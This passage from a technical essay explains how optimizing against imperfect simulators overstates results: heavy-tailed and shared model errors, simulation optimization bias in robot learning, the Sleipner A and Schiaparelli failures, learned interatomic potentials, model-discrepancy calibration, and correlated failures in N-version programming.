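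### When a few errors are very large

The steady improvement in the table depends on the error following a bell curve, whose tails fall off very fast. A *heavy-tailed* error still has rare extreme values, but they are much more common than under a bell curve. This affects how strongly a high score favors a better plan. The next table shows how many times more likely each score is for a plan worth 1 than for a plan worth 0, under three kinds of error. The Laplace distribution has tails that fall off exponentially, and Student's t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, has heavy tails.

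| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,400 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | over 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If half the plans are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and each score is a plan's worth plus an error, the value of the top-scoring plan depends on how the errors are distributed. Under a bell curve, an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is strong evidence that the plan is worth 1. With heavy tails, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of the plan's worth. In an enormous pool, the top-scoring plan is worth an average of 1 under the bell curve, 0.73 under the Laplace distribution, and 0.5 under Student's t, the same as a plan drawn at random.

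Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that this pattern holds whenever the plans' real values are bounded. They also simulated pools of up to 512 plans. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's real value rose and then fell as the pool grew. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 plans, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. A test on a small pool therefore can't guarantee that a larger search is safe.

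*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a similar result for real values with no upper limit. It covers what happens to the average real value of the plans kept as the cut-off score for keeping them rises. If the errors are independent of real value and have sufficiently heavier tails, that average ends up no higher than the average for all plans. If the errors' tails are lighter than exponential, it rises without limit.

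Readers raised two objections to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post by Thomas and Kwa. The first was that a return to the average is hardly a catastrophe. That depends on the average, and in many engineering problems a randomly chosen plan is useless or dangerous. The second, which seems more serious to me, was that errors are rarely independent of real value, because a measure tends to fail in particular kinds of situations.

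Errors that depend on a plan's real value can make matters worse even when no error is extreme. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, real values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for plans worth between −1 and 1, and the model scores all other plans perfectly. Only about one plan in a billion is really worth 6 or more, so a score of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre plan that the model has overrated. However high the cut-off, the plans above it are worth no more than about 1 on average. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because the best of the mediocre plans are the most likely of them to get a very high score.) If the model were equally inaccurate about every plan, the average real value would keep rising with the cut-off.

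Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a heavy-tailed case in which larger errors go with lower real values, and selection drives the real value to its minimum. Bell-curve errors can also do harm if they vary most among bad plans. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the pool size at which the best-scoring bad plan catches up with the best-scoring good one:

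n* = exp( (μ_good − μ_bad)² / (2 (σ_bad − σ_good)²) ),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each group's scores. If good plans score 1 point higher on average but bad plans' scores have a standard deviation 0.3 larger, n* is about 260. If the standard deviation is 0.5 larger, n* is only about 7. The walking robot's fast, unstable gaits had errors of this kind.

How common heavy tails are in practice is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, learned models that score a language model's answers, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Exploits such as the overflowing landing force look more like heavy tails, since the simulator is right about most plans and very wrong about a few. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest as a rough limit that the fraction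 of plans kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and real value. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping only the top 14 percent. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, whereas under bell curves a correlation of about 0.89 was enough for a good shortlist of that size.

### When a second run helps

Some higher-fidelity simulators include random elements, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise. If these cause all of the error, the engineer can get an unbiased score by running the winner again with new random numbers, because the new score played no part in the choice. In the example with 100 plans, the winner's first score averages 3.55 and its second averages 1.77, which is its real value. Averaging the two scores would bring back half of the overstatement, so the engineer has to use the second score alone.

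Many engineering simulators have no random elements, so a second run of the winner returns 3.55 again. The error still differs from plan to plan, so selection has the same effect as before, but rerunning a plan can't reveal its error. An engineer who estimates σ² from repeated runs will get zero, which makes the shrinkage factor 1 and leaves the winning score uncorrected. To estimate σ² properly, the engineer has to compare the simulator with reality on several plans chosen without looking at their scores.

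### Simulation optimization bias in robot learning

Robotics researchers can make a deterministic simulator partly random by varying its physical settings, such as masses, friction and delays. They then train a policy on many versions of the simulator at once, a technique called *domain randomization*. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the optimizer's curse applies here too. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over all possible versions, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n versions used in training. The *simulation optimization bias* is

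E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ),

and it is never negative. The policy that is best over all versions is one of the options in the first maximum, so the first term is at least as large as the second. The bias shrinks as n grows.

Nobody can compute this bias directly, because it involves infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one. Their algorithm works as follows:

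1. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulator versions.
2. It draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate against each reference policy on the versions that the reference trained on, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and records how much better the reference does.
4. If the candidate does better on some version, the algorithm looks for a stronger reference there, and otherwise counts the gap as zero.
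5. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the average gap. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, training ends. Otherwise the algorithm starts again with more versions.

The reference policies have an advantage because they, unlike the candidate, trained on the test versions. This makes the estimated gap too large on average, which is a conservative error, but the estimate may be too small if training produces poor reference policies. The method also takes a lot of computing because every round trains several policies and keeps only one.

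Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single version of the simulator failed in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and in all ten with the pole. Policies from the new algorithm mostly succeeded, but so did those from an older method that also varied the simulator. The experiment is therefore better evidence for varying the simulator, known as domain randomization, than for the estimate of the gap. The estimate also assumes that reality resembles one of the simulator versions. The gap between simulation and reality was larger for the cart, and Muratore and colleagues suspect this was due to effects that none of the versions included, such as wear on a plastic gear.

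### When the check becomes part of the search

A new score is a fair test only if the search hasn't used the check's earlier results. When a plan fails the check, the engineer often adds a penalty or changes a setting and searches again. Each new attempt gives a bad plan another chance to pass. If a bad plan passes 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 bad plans passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

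Most of the methods in the earlier sections feed high-fidelity scores back into the search to correct the low-fidelity model's errors. But a plan then has to do well on both scores, and it can do well on the high-fidelity score because of an error in that model. In the genetic-circuit experiments, which showed the same pattern with a low-fidelity score, more search clearly raised regret only when the language model received the scores. The best high-fidelity score at the end of such a search is the maximum over all the high-fidelity runs, so it needs the same correction as any other winning score.

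One remedy is to reserve some test scenarios, such as rooms, loads or weather conditions, that the search never sees. If scores vary between scenarios along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average over m scenarios has a standard error of σ/√m. When the engineer takes the best of k plans on that average, the expected overstatement is at most

σ √(2 ln k / m).

With 100 scenarios, 20 plans and σ = 1, the limit is 0.24. The formula assumes that the engineer fixed the list of plans in advance, but it also covers a search that receives only pass or fail results and stops at the first success. The next plan in such a search depends only on how many plans have failed, so the 20 possible plans are still a fixed list. If the search continues after successes, its 20 tests could lead to about a million different plans, and the limit rises to 0.53. Exact scores allow far more possible plans.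 An engineer who has to reuse a check should therefore give the search as little information from it as possible and count how often the search uses it.

Another remedy is to limit how many candidates are compared. Gui and colleagues tested this on language models' answers to test questions, using 65 combinations of task and reward model. In six combinations, all on programming tasks, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. The researchers used half of the data to choose the limit and the other half to test it. In those six cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 answers. Across all 65, the gain was less than 1 point. Choosing the limit requires knowing which answers are correct, and for a physical plan that knowledge comes from real trials.

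Reserved scenarios can only reveal errors that vary between scenarios. Plan R, the quadcopter's short cut, would still score about 6 points too high when averaged over 100 simulated rooms with different furniture.

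## Errors that the cheap and expensive models share

When a plan scores well in both models, the engineer still has to estimate how well it will do in reality. The previous section's shrinkage formula deals with one score and one error, so an engineer with two scores also has to allow for the error that both models share.

### Estimating the real value from two scores

As before, the cheap score is T + S + A and the expensive score is T + S + B. Suppose that the real value T, the shared error S, and the level-specific errors A and B are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances τ², σS², σA², and σB². Both scores are then noisy measurements of T + S.

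The first step estimates the sum. Each score counts in proportion to its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its own error. The prior expectation that the sum is near zero also counts, with precision 1/(τ² + σS²):

M = (cheap/σA² + expensive/σB²) / (1/(τ² + σS²) + 1/σA² + 1/σB²).

The second step divides M between T and S. The scores contain no information about that split, so each part gets a share in proportion to its variance:

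expected real value = [τ² / (τ² + σS²)] · M.

For example, a plan's real value T, the error S that both models share and the cheap model's own error A might each have a standard deviation of 1, and the expensive model's own error B a standard deviation of 0.3. All four are independent with mean zero. The cheap model scores the plan at 4 and the expensive model scores it at 3. The estimate of M = T + S is an average of the two scores and the prior mean of zero, weighted by their precisions of 1, 11.1 and 0.5, which gives (4 + 33.3)/12.6 = 2.96. Half of this is attributed to T, because T and S have equal variance. The plan's expected real value is therefore 1.48, about half the score of 3 with which it passed the check.

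The variance that remains is

τ²σS²/(τ² + σS²) + [τ²/(τ² + σS²)]² / (total precision) = 0.50 + 0.02,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.72. Before the expensive run, the cheap score alone gave an estimate of 1.33 ± 0.82, so the check reduced the uncertainty only a little. Improving the expensive model would hardly help, because its own error affects only the 0.02. The last column of the table shows the estimate if that error were zero.

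| Standard deviation of S | Share of M credited to T | Expected real value | With a noiseless expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.85 ± 0.28 | 3.00 ± 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.31 ± 0.50 | 2.40 ± 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.48 ± 0.72 | 1.50 ± 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.61 ± 0.90 | 0.60 ± 0.89 |

A rough real-world measurement is more useful. A real trial with an independent error as large as the cheap model's, which is 1, would cut the standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.58.

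Ignoring the shared error can make a weak plan look safe. Suppose the plan is acceptable if its real value is at least 2. An engineer who treats all the variation in T + S as real will forecast 2.96 ± 0.28 and put the chance of success above 99.9 percent, when it is actually about 24 percent.

The engineer cannot determine σS from simulated scores alone, however many there are. The covariance between the two models' scores is τ² + σS², which is 2 in this example. It would also be 2 if the models shared no error and the plans differed more in real value. As with the error variance in the previous section, the engineer needs real trials of unselected plans to separate the two terms. If S is unrelated to T, the covariance between the scores and the real results is τ² alone.

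The fixed share also depends on the assumption of bell curves. If the shared error S has heavy tails, an extremely high score is more likely to come from S than the formula implies.

### How two models come to share an error

The two models most obviously share an error when both leave out the same physics, for example when both treat the air under the quadcopter's shelf as still. A finer time step does not add the missing airflow, so somebody has to know that the effect matters and model it.

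Two simulators with quite different physics can also read the same wrong input. If a file gives the drone's mass without its battery, every simulator that uses the file will overestimate how fast the drone can climb.

Calibration data can also cause shared errors. Engineers often tune several models to one set of tests, so an instrument that reads too high biases them all. Even with perfect instruments, fitting a model that lacks some effect changes its other parameters to compensate, and *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) warns that this often biases those parameters. Two models that lack the same effect can then both match the tests but be wrong in similar ways under other conditions.

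The simulators also share the rule that turns a simulation into a score. Suppose the quadcopter's score counts only crossing time and damage to the drone. A path close over a desk might knock a vase to the floor. A perfect simulator would predict the fall, but the path would still get a high score.

A surrogate trained on the expensive model is an extreme case. Its score is the expensive model's score plus a fitting error, so the two models share all of the expensive model's error and B is zero. Running the expensive model on the surrogate's best plan then tests only how well the surrogate fits the expensive model.

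A *finite element* program divides a structure into small blocks, called elements, and approximately solves the equations of mechanics on them. Engineers routinely repeat the calculation with smaller elements to see whether the answer changes. This checks how accurately the program solves its equations, but it is easy to mistake for a test against reality. Suppose the exact solution is a force of 100, and halving the size of the elements divides the error by four. Three successive runs might give 80, 95 and 98.75. The changes shrink from 15 to 3.75, so the engineer correctly concludes that the calculation is converging. But if the real force is 130 because the equations leave something out, the runs are converging to an answer that is 30 too low.

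### Sleipner A and the limits of a finer mesh

On 23 August 1991, the huge hollow concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a submersion test. Workers heard a loud bang, and the structure was gone within 18 minutes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), which describes the operator's own investigation. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, put the total economic loss at about $700 million.

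The base was a cluster of cells 12 metres across. Where the cells met, they enclosed triangular spaces called tricells, whose walls had to withstand water pressure. The designers divided the concrete structure into 23,000 finite elements to calculate the forces. In the area that failed, the calculated shear forces, which push neighbouring parts of a wall in opposite directions, were 53 percent of the correct values. The wall that gave way contained no stirrups, the steel bars that resist shear, and Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* attributes their absence to this underestimate.

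A finer analysis would have caught this error. SINTEF traces it to an inaccurate finite element approximation of the tricell, and the equations were ordinary ones for elastic material. In this section's terms, it belonged to A, the cheap model's own error. NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, has turned it into an exercise in which readers start with a basic model of one sixth of a tricell and refine the mesh to improve the solution. The original designers relied on the overall analysis, with few independent checks of its results.

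However, correct forces would not have saved the design. The designers had given the joints between the walls the same shear reinforcement as the walls, instead of designing the joints separately, and had detailed some of the steel badly. The investigators concluded that the joint needed its own detailed analysis whatever the forces were. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) likewise attributes the accident to two simultaneous errors, one in the finite element analysis and one in the reinforcement. A finer mesh would have exposed the first, but an engineer who used the corrected forces in the same design procedure would have repeated the second. Canadian Consulting Engineer describes an analysis in which the tricell could have resisted about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if certain steel bars had been about half a metre longer.

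### Schiaparelli and the parachute model

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency sent to Mars in 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of the board that investigated its crash.

The project checked the descent before launch in two main ways. Engineers ran a simulator of the whole entry, descent and landing many times with randomly varied conditions. They also used a test bench that ran the flight software on electronics like those in the lander. The bench had more realistic hardware, but it had to run in real time, so it used simplified models of the parachute and the air. Both the simulator and the bench left out the disturbances that occur as a parachute opens, such as the canopy's sideways movement and the rapid changes in its open area.

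Schiaparelli's parachute opened above Mars at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. For a moment it turned faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor set a warning flag, and while the flag remained set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down. Combined with correct radar distances, this orientation gave a negative altitude, so the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off at a height of about 3.7 kilometres. The lander hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

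After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed parachute model and found many cases where the lander would have turned faster than the sensor's limit. NASA's wind tunnel tests and earlier flights at similar speeds also gave reason to expect such violent motion. The physics was known, but neither of the project's checks included it.

Both checks also missed a wrong assumption about the sensor. The project believed the warning flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but the real flag lasted much longer. The main contractor, not the sensor's supplier, had written the sensor model used in the simulations. The bench included a version of the real sensor, but engineers couldn't make it sense rotation there and used it only to test the electrical connections and the signs of its signals. The board thought a 15-millisecond flag would probably have allowed a safe landing even with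 the parachute's unexpected motion. The crash therefore depended on both errors, as well as on software that accepted a negative altitude.

More runs of the same simulator would not have corrected the parachute model. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if one component is unrepresentative, the results of randomised runs become meaningless, and recommends adding deliberate worst-case tests. Simulations before the flight had shown that turning rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but nobody investigated the worst conditions around that case. The high-altitude parachute drop that the project had cancelled could also have missed the problem, because it would have been slower than sound, and the violent forces grow rapidly only above about 1.4 times the speed of sound.

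Later flight data support the board's criticism of the parachute model. *Exploitation of ESA Flight Data* (Johnstone, Stindt and colleagues, 2019) compared a simulator with measurements from a different supersonic parachute test. Just after the parachute opened, the capsule again swung faster than the simulator predicted. A correction developed after Schiaparelli made the model match the peak, but the simulated swinging still died away too slowly. The paper also mentions that others have explained the Schiaparelli failure differently.

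### Learned potentials and the calculations behind them

In materials discovery, a computer searches through huge numbers of candidate crystals, whereas nobody used an optimizer to find Schiaparelli's descent or Sleipner's tricells. Researchers also often train the lower-fidelity model directly on the higher-fidelity model's results.

In searches for low-energy crystals, the higher-fidelity model is usually *density functional theory* (DFT), which approximates quantum mechanics to calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. DFT relies on an approximate formula, called a functional, for part of the electrons' energy. The most widely used functional is PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof. A *learned potential* is a neural network trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces far faster. Researchers search for crystals with the potential, then check the best ones with DFT.

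Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A wrong ground-state structure of HfO2 predicted by machine-learning interatomic potentials*, trained a potential on PBE calculations for hafnium dioxide, a material used in microelectronics, and searched for the crystal structure with the lowest energy. The search returned a structure that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported before. Its computed energy was 17 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per HfO₂ unit below that of the structure that experiments have firmly established as the most stable.

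Publicly available potentials trained on PBE data also ranked the new HfO₂ structure as the most stable, and so did PBE itself. A poor fit to PBE did not cause this ranking, since the original potential's average error was 1.43 meV per atom, or about 4 meV per HfO₂ unit, much less than the 17 meV gap. PBE overestimates the stability of bulky, loosely packed structures of this material, and the potentials reproduced that error. The new structure was not the most stable under any of four other functionals, and under one of them it was the least stable of all those considered. The usual check against PBE would therefore have missed the error, as would switching to another PBE-trained potential.

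A related pattern appears in lead titanate, a crystal with a natural electric polarization that disappears above a transition temperature. *An Exchange-Correlation Functional for Fast and Accurate Modeling of Ferroelectric Perovskites* (2026) reports that a general-purpose potential trained on PBE-type data predicted one side of the crystal's repeating cell to be 6 percent longer than in experiment. It also overestimated the transition temperature, as PBE does. A potential trained with a different functional reproduced both the structure and the temperature accurately, so the errors came from the training calculations rather than the network.

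Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025), in *UniFFBench*, call the usual way of evaluating potentials circular, because developers train them on DFT results and then test them against similar DFT results. They compared six general-purpose potentials with experimental data on about 1,500 minerals. Two of the six failed in more than 85 percent of simulations. The other four were much more stable, but their average density errors still exceeded the 2 to 3 percent acceptable in practical work. Two newer potentials trained on far more data completed every simulation, yet their density errors were 5.3 and 6.9 percent. Errors were larger for chemical environments that were rare in the training data, which suggests that some of the error comes from poor fitting rather than from DFT.

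Many potentials come with an estimate of their own uncertainty, but it normally measures the distance from the DFT reference. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, built an estimate of the distance from experiment instead. They trained five potentials, each on a different version of DFT, and combined their predictions:

prediction = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₅V₅, with weights that add up to 1.

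The five potentials were combined using a distribution of weights, chosen to make the spread of predictions match the actual errors on measured properties of up to 222 molecules and 44 solids, after some outliers were removed. On the densities and structures of liquids, which were not used for calibration, the combination was about as accurate as the best of the DFT methods, and its spread gave a useful indication of reliability. But the weights always add up to 1, so if all five potentials give the same wrong energy, every combination gives that energy too, with no spread. Such shared errors are more likely because training data limited the choice of DFT methods mostly to PBE and its close relatives.

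### What happens when chemists make the predicted compounds

The most direct test is to make the predicted materials. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 three-element compounds that large DFT databases list as stable or nearly stable. A database counts a compound as stable if no mixture of other known or predicted phases with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The researchers melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and identified the products with X-rays.

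Eight of the 34 formed the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition, and other researchers had already reported three of those eight. Only three were entirely new compounds in a predicted structure. Ten others formed a disordered version, in which elements share positions that the prediction assigns to one element each. For three of those ten, the X-ray data fitted the ordered and disordered versions equally well. Most of the rest separated into several phases.

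For every candidate, the databases calculate the energy of a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. They leave out the effects of heat, which favours disorder, and of rapid cooling, which can preserve that disorder. None of the 14 compounds with an estimated chance of disorder above one half formed as predicted. The estimates came from a separate statistical model that uses only the chemical formula. More precise calculations on the same ordered crystals at absolute zero would not have exposed the problem.

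A model that needs little computing can still add information if it calculates something the first ranking ignored. Di Gianluca and colleagues used MatterSim, one of the PBE-trained potentials that gave the wrong result for hafnium dioxide, to test whether the atoms in each predicted crystal would return to their places after a small push. For eight compounds, every structure the databases listed as stable failed this test, and none of the eight formed. Eleven compounds passed the test, had a low predicted chance of disorder and were stable according to one of the databases. Eight of these 11 formed, compared with none of the other 23. The researchers derived these three criteria from the same 34 results, so the criteria need testing on new compounds.

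An earlier search by Gautier and colleagues, which Di Gianluca and colleagues discuss, did much better: 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed in the expected structure. That search covered a single well-understood chemical family. Its six purest products were also at least 130 meV per atom more stable than the competing phases, about five times the typical margin among the eight successes in the 2026 experiment. A shared error of ordinary size is less likely to reverse a ranking when the margin is that wide.

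A laboratory result can depend on the same assumptions as the prediction it tests. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a dispute over an earlier experiment that reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Critics re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new, and that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. A later correction gave 36 successes out of 57, counting partly disordered versions, and explained that "new" meant new to the prediction system. Researchers who fit only the predicted structure to such data repeat the simulation's assumption, so to detect disorder they have to fit both ordered and disordered structures.

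### Measuring the gap between a model and reality

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced the standard way to represent a model's error explicitly. For a design x, they write

measurement(x) = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where θ stands for adjustable parameters, ε is measurement noise and δ(x) is the *model discrepancy*, the difference between reality and the model with its best parameters. The co-kriging formula in the Bayesian optimization section also contained a δ, but that one was the difference between two models. Here, if the model is the expensive one, δ equals −(S + B), so it does include the shared error. The usual choice for δ is a Gaussian process.

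An invented example shows how this works and where it fails. A propeller's thrust at blade setting x, from 1 to 10, is 2x − 0.15x², because the blades stall at steep settings. An engineer has two models of the propeller, and in both the thrust is θx. The engineer measures the thrust at the four lowest settings and gets 1.85, 3.4, 4.65 and 5.6. The best-fitting θ is 1.5, which leaves errors of 0.4 or less. The engineer then fits a Gaussian process with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a length scale of 2 to those errors.

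| Setting | Model alone | Model plus δ | Real thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.07 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 15.0 ± 0.4 | 5.0 |

Between the measured settings, the correction works almost perfectly. But a search for the highest thrust picks setting 10, which is 6 units from the nearest measurement. That measurement has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the error at setting 10, so the correction returns to zero and the corrected score is three times the real thrust. Setting 10 actually produces less thrust than setting 4, which the engineer had already measured at 5.6. The margin of ±0.4 doesn't protect against this mistake because it reflects the small errors at the tested settings.

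The split between θ and δ is also arbitrary. With θ set to 2, a different δ fits the same four measurements exactly. The corrected thrust at setting 2.5 hardly changes, but at setting 10 it rises to about 20. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the general pattern, in which the method can give unreasonable parameter values but predicts the physical response more robustly. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) adds that the inferred parameters depend on what the analyst assumes about δ beforehand.

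Only physical measurements can inform δ, because the shared error cancels out when the two models are compared. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out that without data on the quantity an engineer wants to predict, nobody can calibrate or test a discrepancy term for it. Schiaparelli's engineers would have needed data on how a parachute behaves as it opens at twice the speed of sound, which measurements of its slower descent would not have provided.

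Optimized plans are a particularly hard case because a search tends to leave the region where engineers have collected data. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) warns that a discrepancy learned under one set of conditions may not apply under another, and that Gaussian processes can make large errors outside their training range. In hafnium dioxide, an error appears only when the calculation lets the crystal's repeating cell change size and shape. Tang and colleagues calculated the energy needed to reverse the material's polarization along four paths. With the cell fixed, the PBE functional and one that ranks the crystal structures correctly gave similar results. When the cell could change, the results diverged, and along one path PBE led through a different intermediate structure. Comparing the two functionals only on fixed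 cells would have given an engineer little reason to distrust PBE.

Knowing which physics is missing can help. An engineer who knows that blades stall can start δ from the assumption that the model overestimates thrust by a growing amount at steep settings, instead of assuming that δ averages zero everywhere. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* also suggests measuring several outputs, or measuring under several operating conditions, to separate wrong parameters from missing physics. Both remedies need data near the plan the search has chosen. A single measurement at setting 10 would lower the corrected score there from 15 to 5. More measurements between settings 1 and 4 could not do this without an assumption about how the error grows.

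## How often independently built programs fail together

When engineers can't take real-world measurements near the plan that a search has chosen, they may check the plan with a simulator written by another team. They hope that if the two teams share no code, the second will repeat the first one's mistakes only by chance. Software engineers had the same hope for safety-critical programs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, a computer runs them all on each input, and a vote decides the output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

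### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

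Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' separate failure rates. The formula predicts about 126 such inputs in a million, but there were 1,255. The excess is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), far too large to be luck. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

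In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other failed on. In a million tests, one of the Irvine programs failed 936 times and one of the Virginia programs failed 323 times. If their failures were independent, they would probably never fail on the same input, since the expected number of shared failures is 0.3. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on, although the students who wrote them lived 3,000 miles apart.

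Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that compilers and ordinary testing tend to catch the mistakes only one person makes and miss the common ones.

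Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students argued that the programs were small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They added that their own experiments had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

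Their most important point is that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently. Many of the joint failures in 1986 came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA papers reported no statistical test of independence. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence and also rejected it. On quality, the 1986 programs failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment, although that experiment may have used deliberately difficult tests. The students had also done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests.

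The objection about students and small programs is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson accept that professionals might produce different results, but they see no reason to expect fewer joint failures. One participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet faults in that person's program caused failures that were correlated with failures in the program of a student who had never worked professionally.

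### Why separate teams do not produce separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if the teams never influence each other. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. Two separately drawn programs both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so on any given input their failures are independent. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

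E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the rate of joint failure if the programs' failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so on average over possible pairs, two programs drawn in this way fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

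Suppose θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, is 0.1 for 1 percent of inputs and 0 for the rest. A random program then fails on one input in 1,000. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. This is because any input that makes one program fail must be in that 1 percent, where the other program also has a 10 percent chance of failing.

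Additional versions therefore help less than engineers might expect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a vote among five would cut this to less than one in a billion, but with realistic variation in how difficult inputs are, reaching that rate would take 17 programs. Voting can even make failures more common. If 60 percent of programs fail on a particular input, a majority vote among three fails on it 65 percent of the time, and a vote among 21 fails about 83 percent of the time.

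Plan R, the quadcopter's shortcut under the shelf, is an extreme case of a hard input. If every team treats the air in the gap as still, every team's simulator gives the plan too high a score, so θ is 1 and adding a third or fourth simulator would not reveal the error.

### Choosing deliberately different methods

A team that works in a different way may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that a program from each fails on the same input becomes

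E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose each method has a 10 percent failure rate on its own hard 1 percent of inputs and never fails elsewhere. The table shows how the joint failure rate depends on the overlap between the two sets of hard inputs.

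| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 1% | 1 (the same as independence) |
| 0% | 0 |

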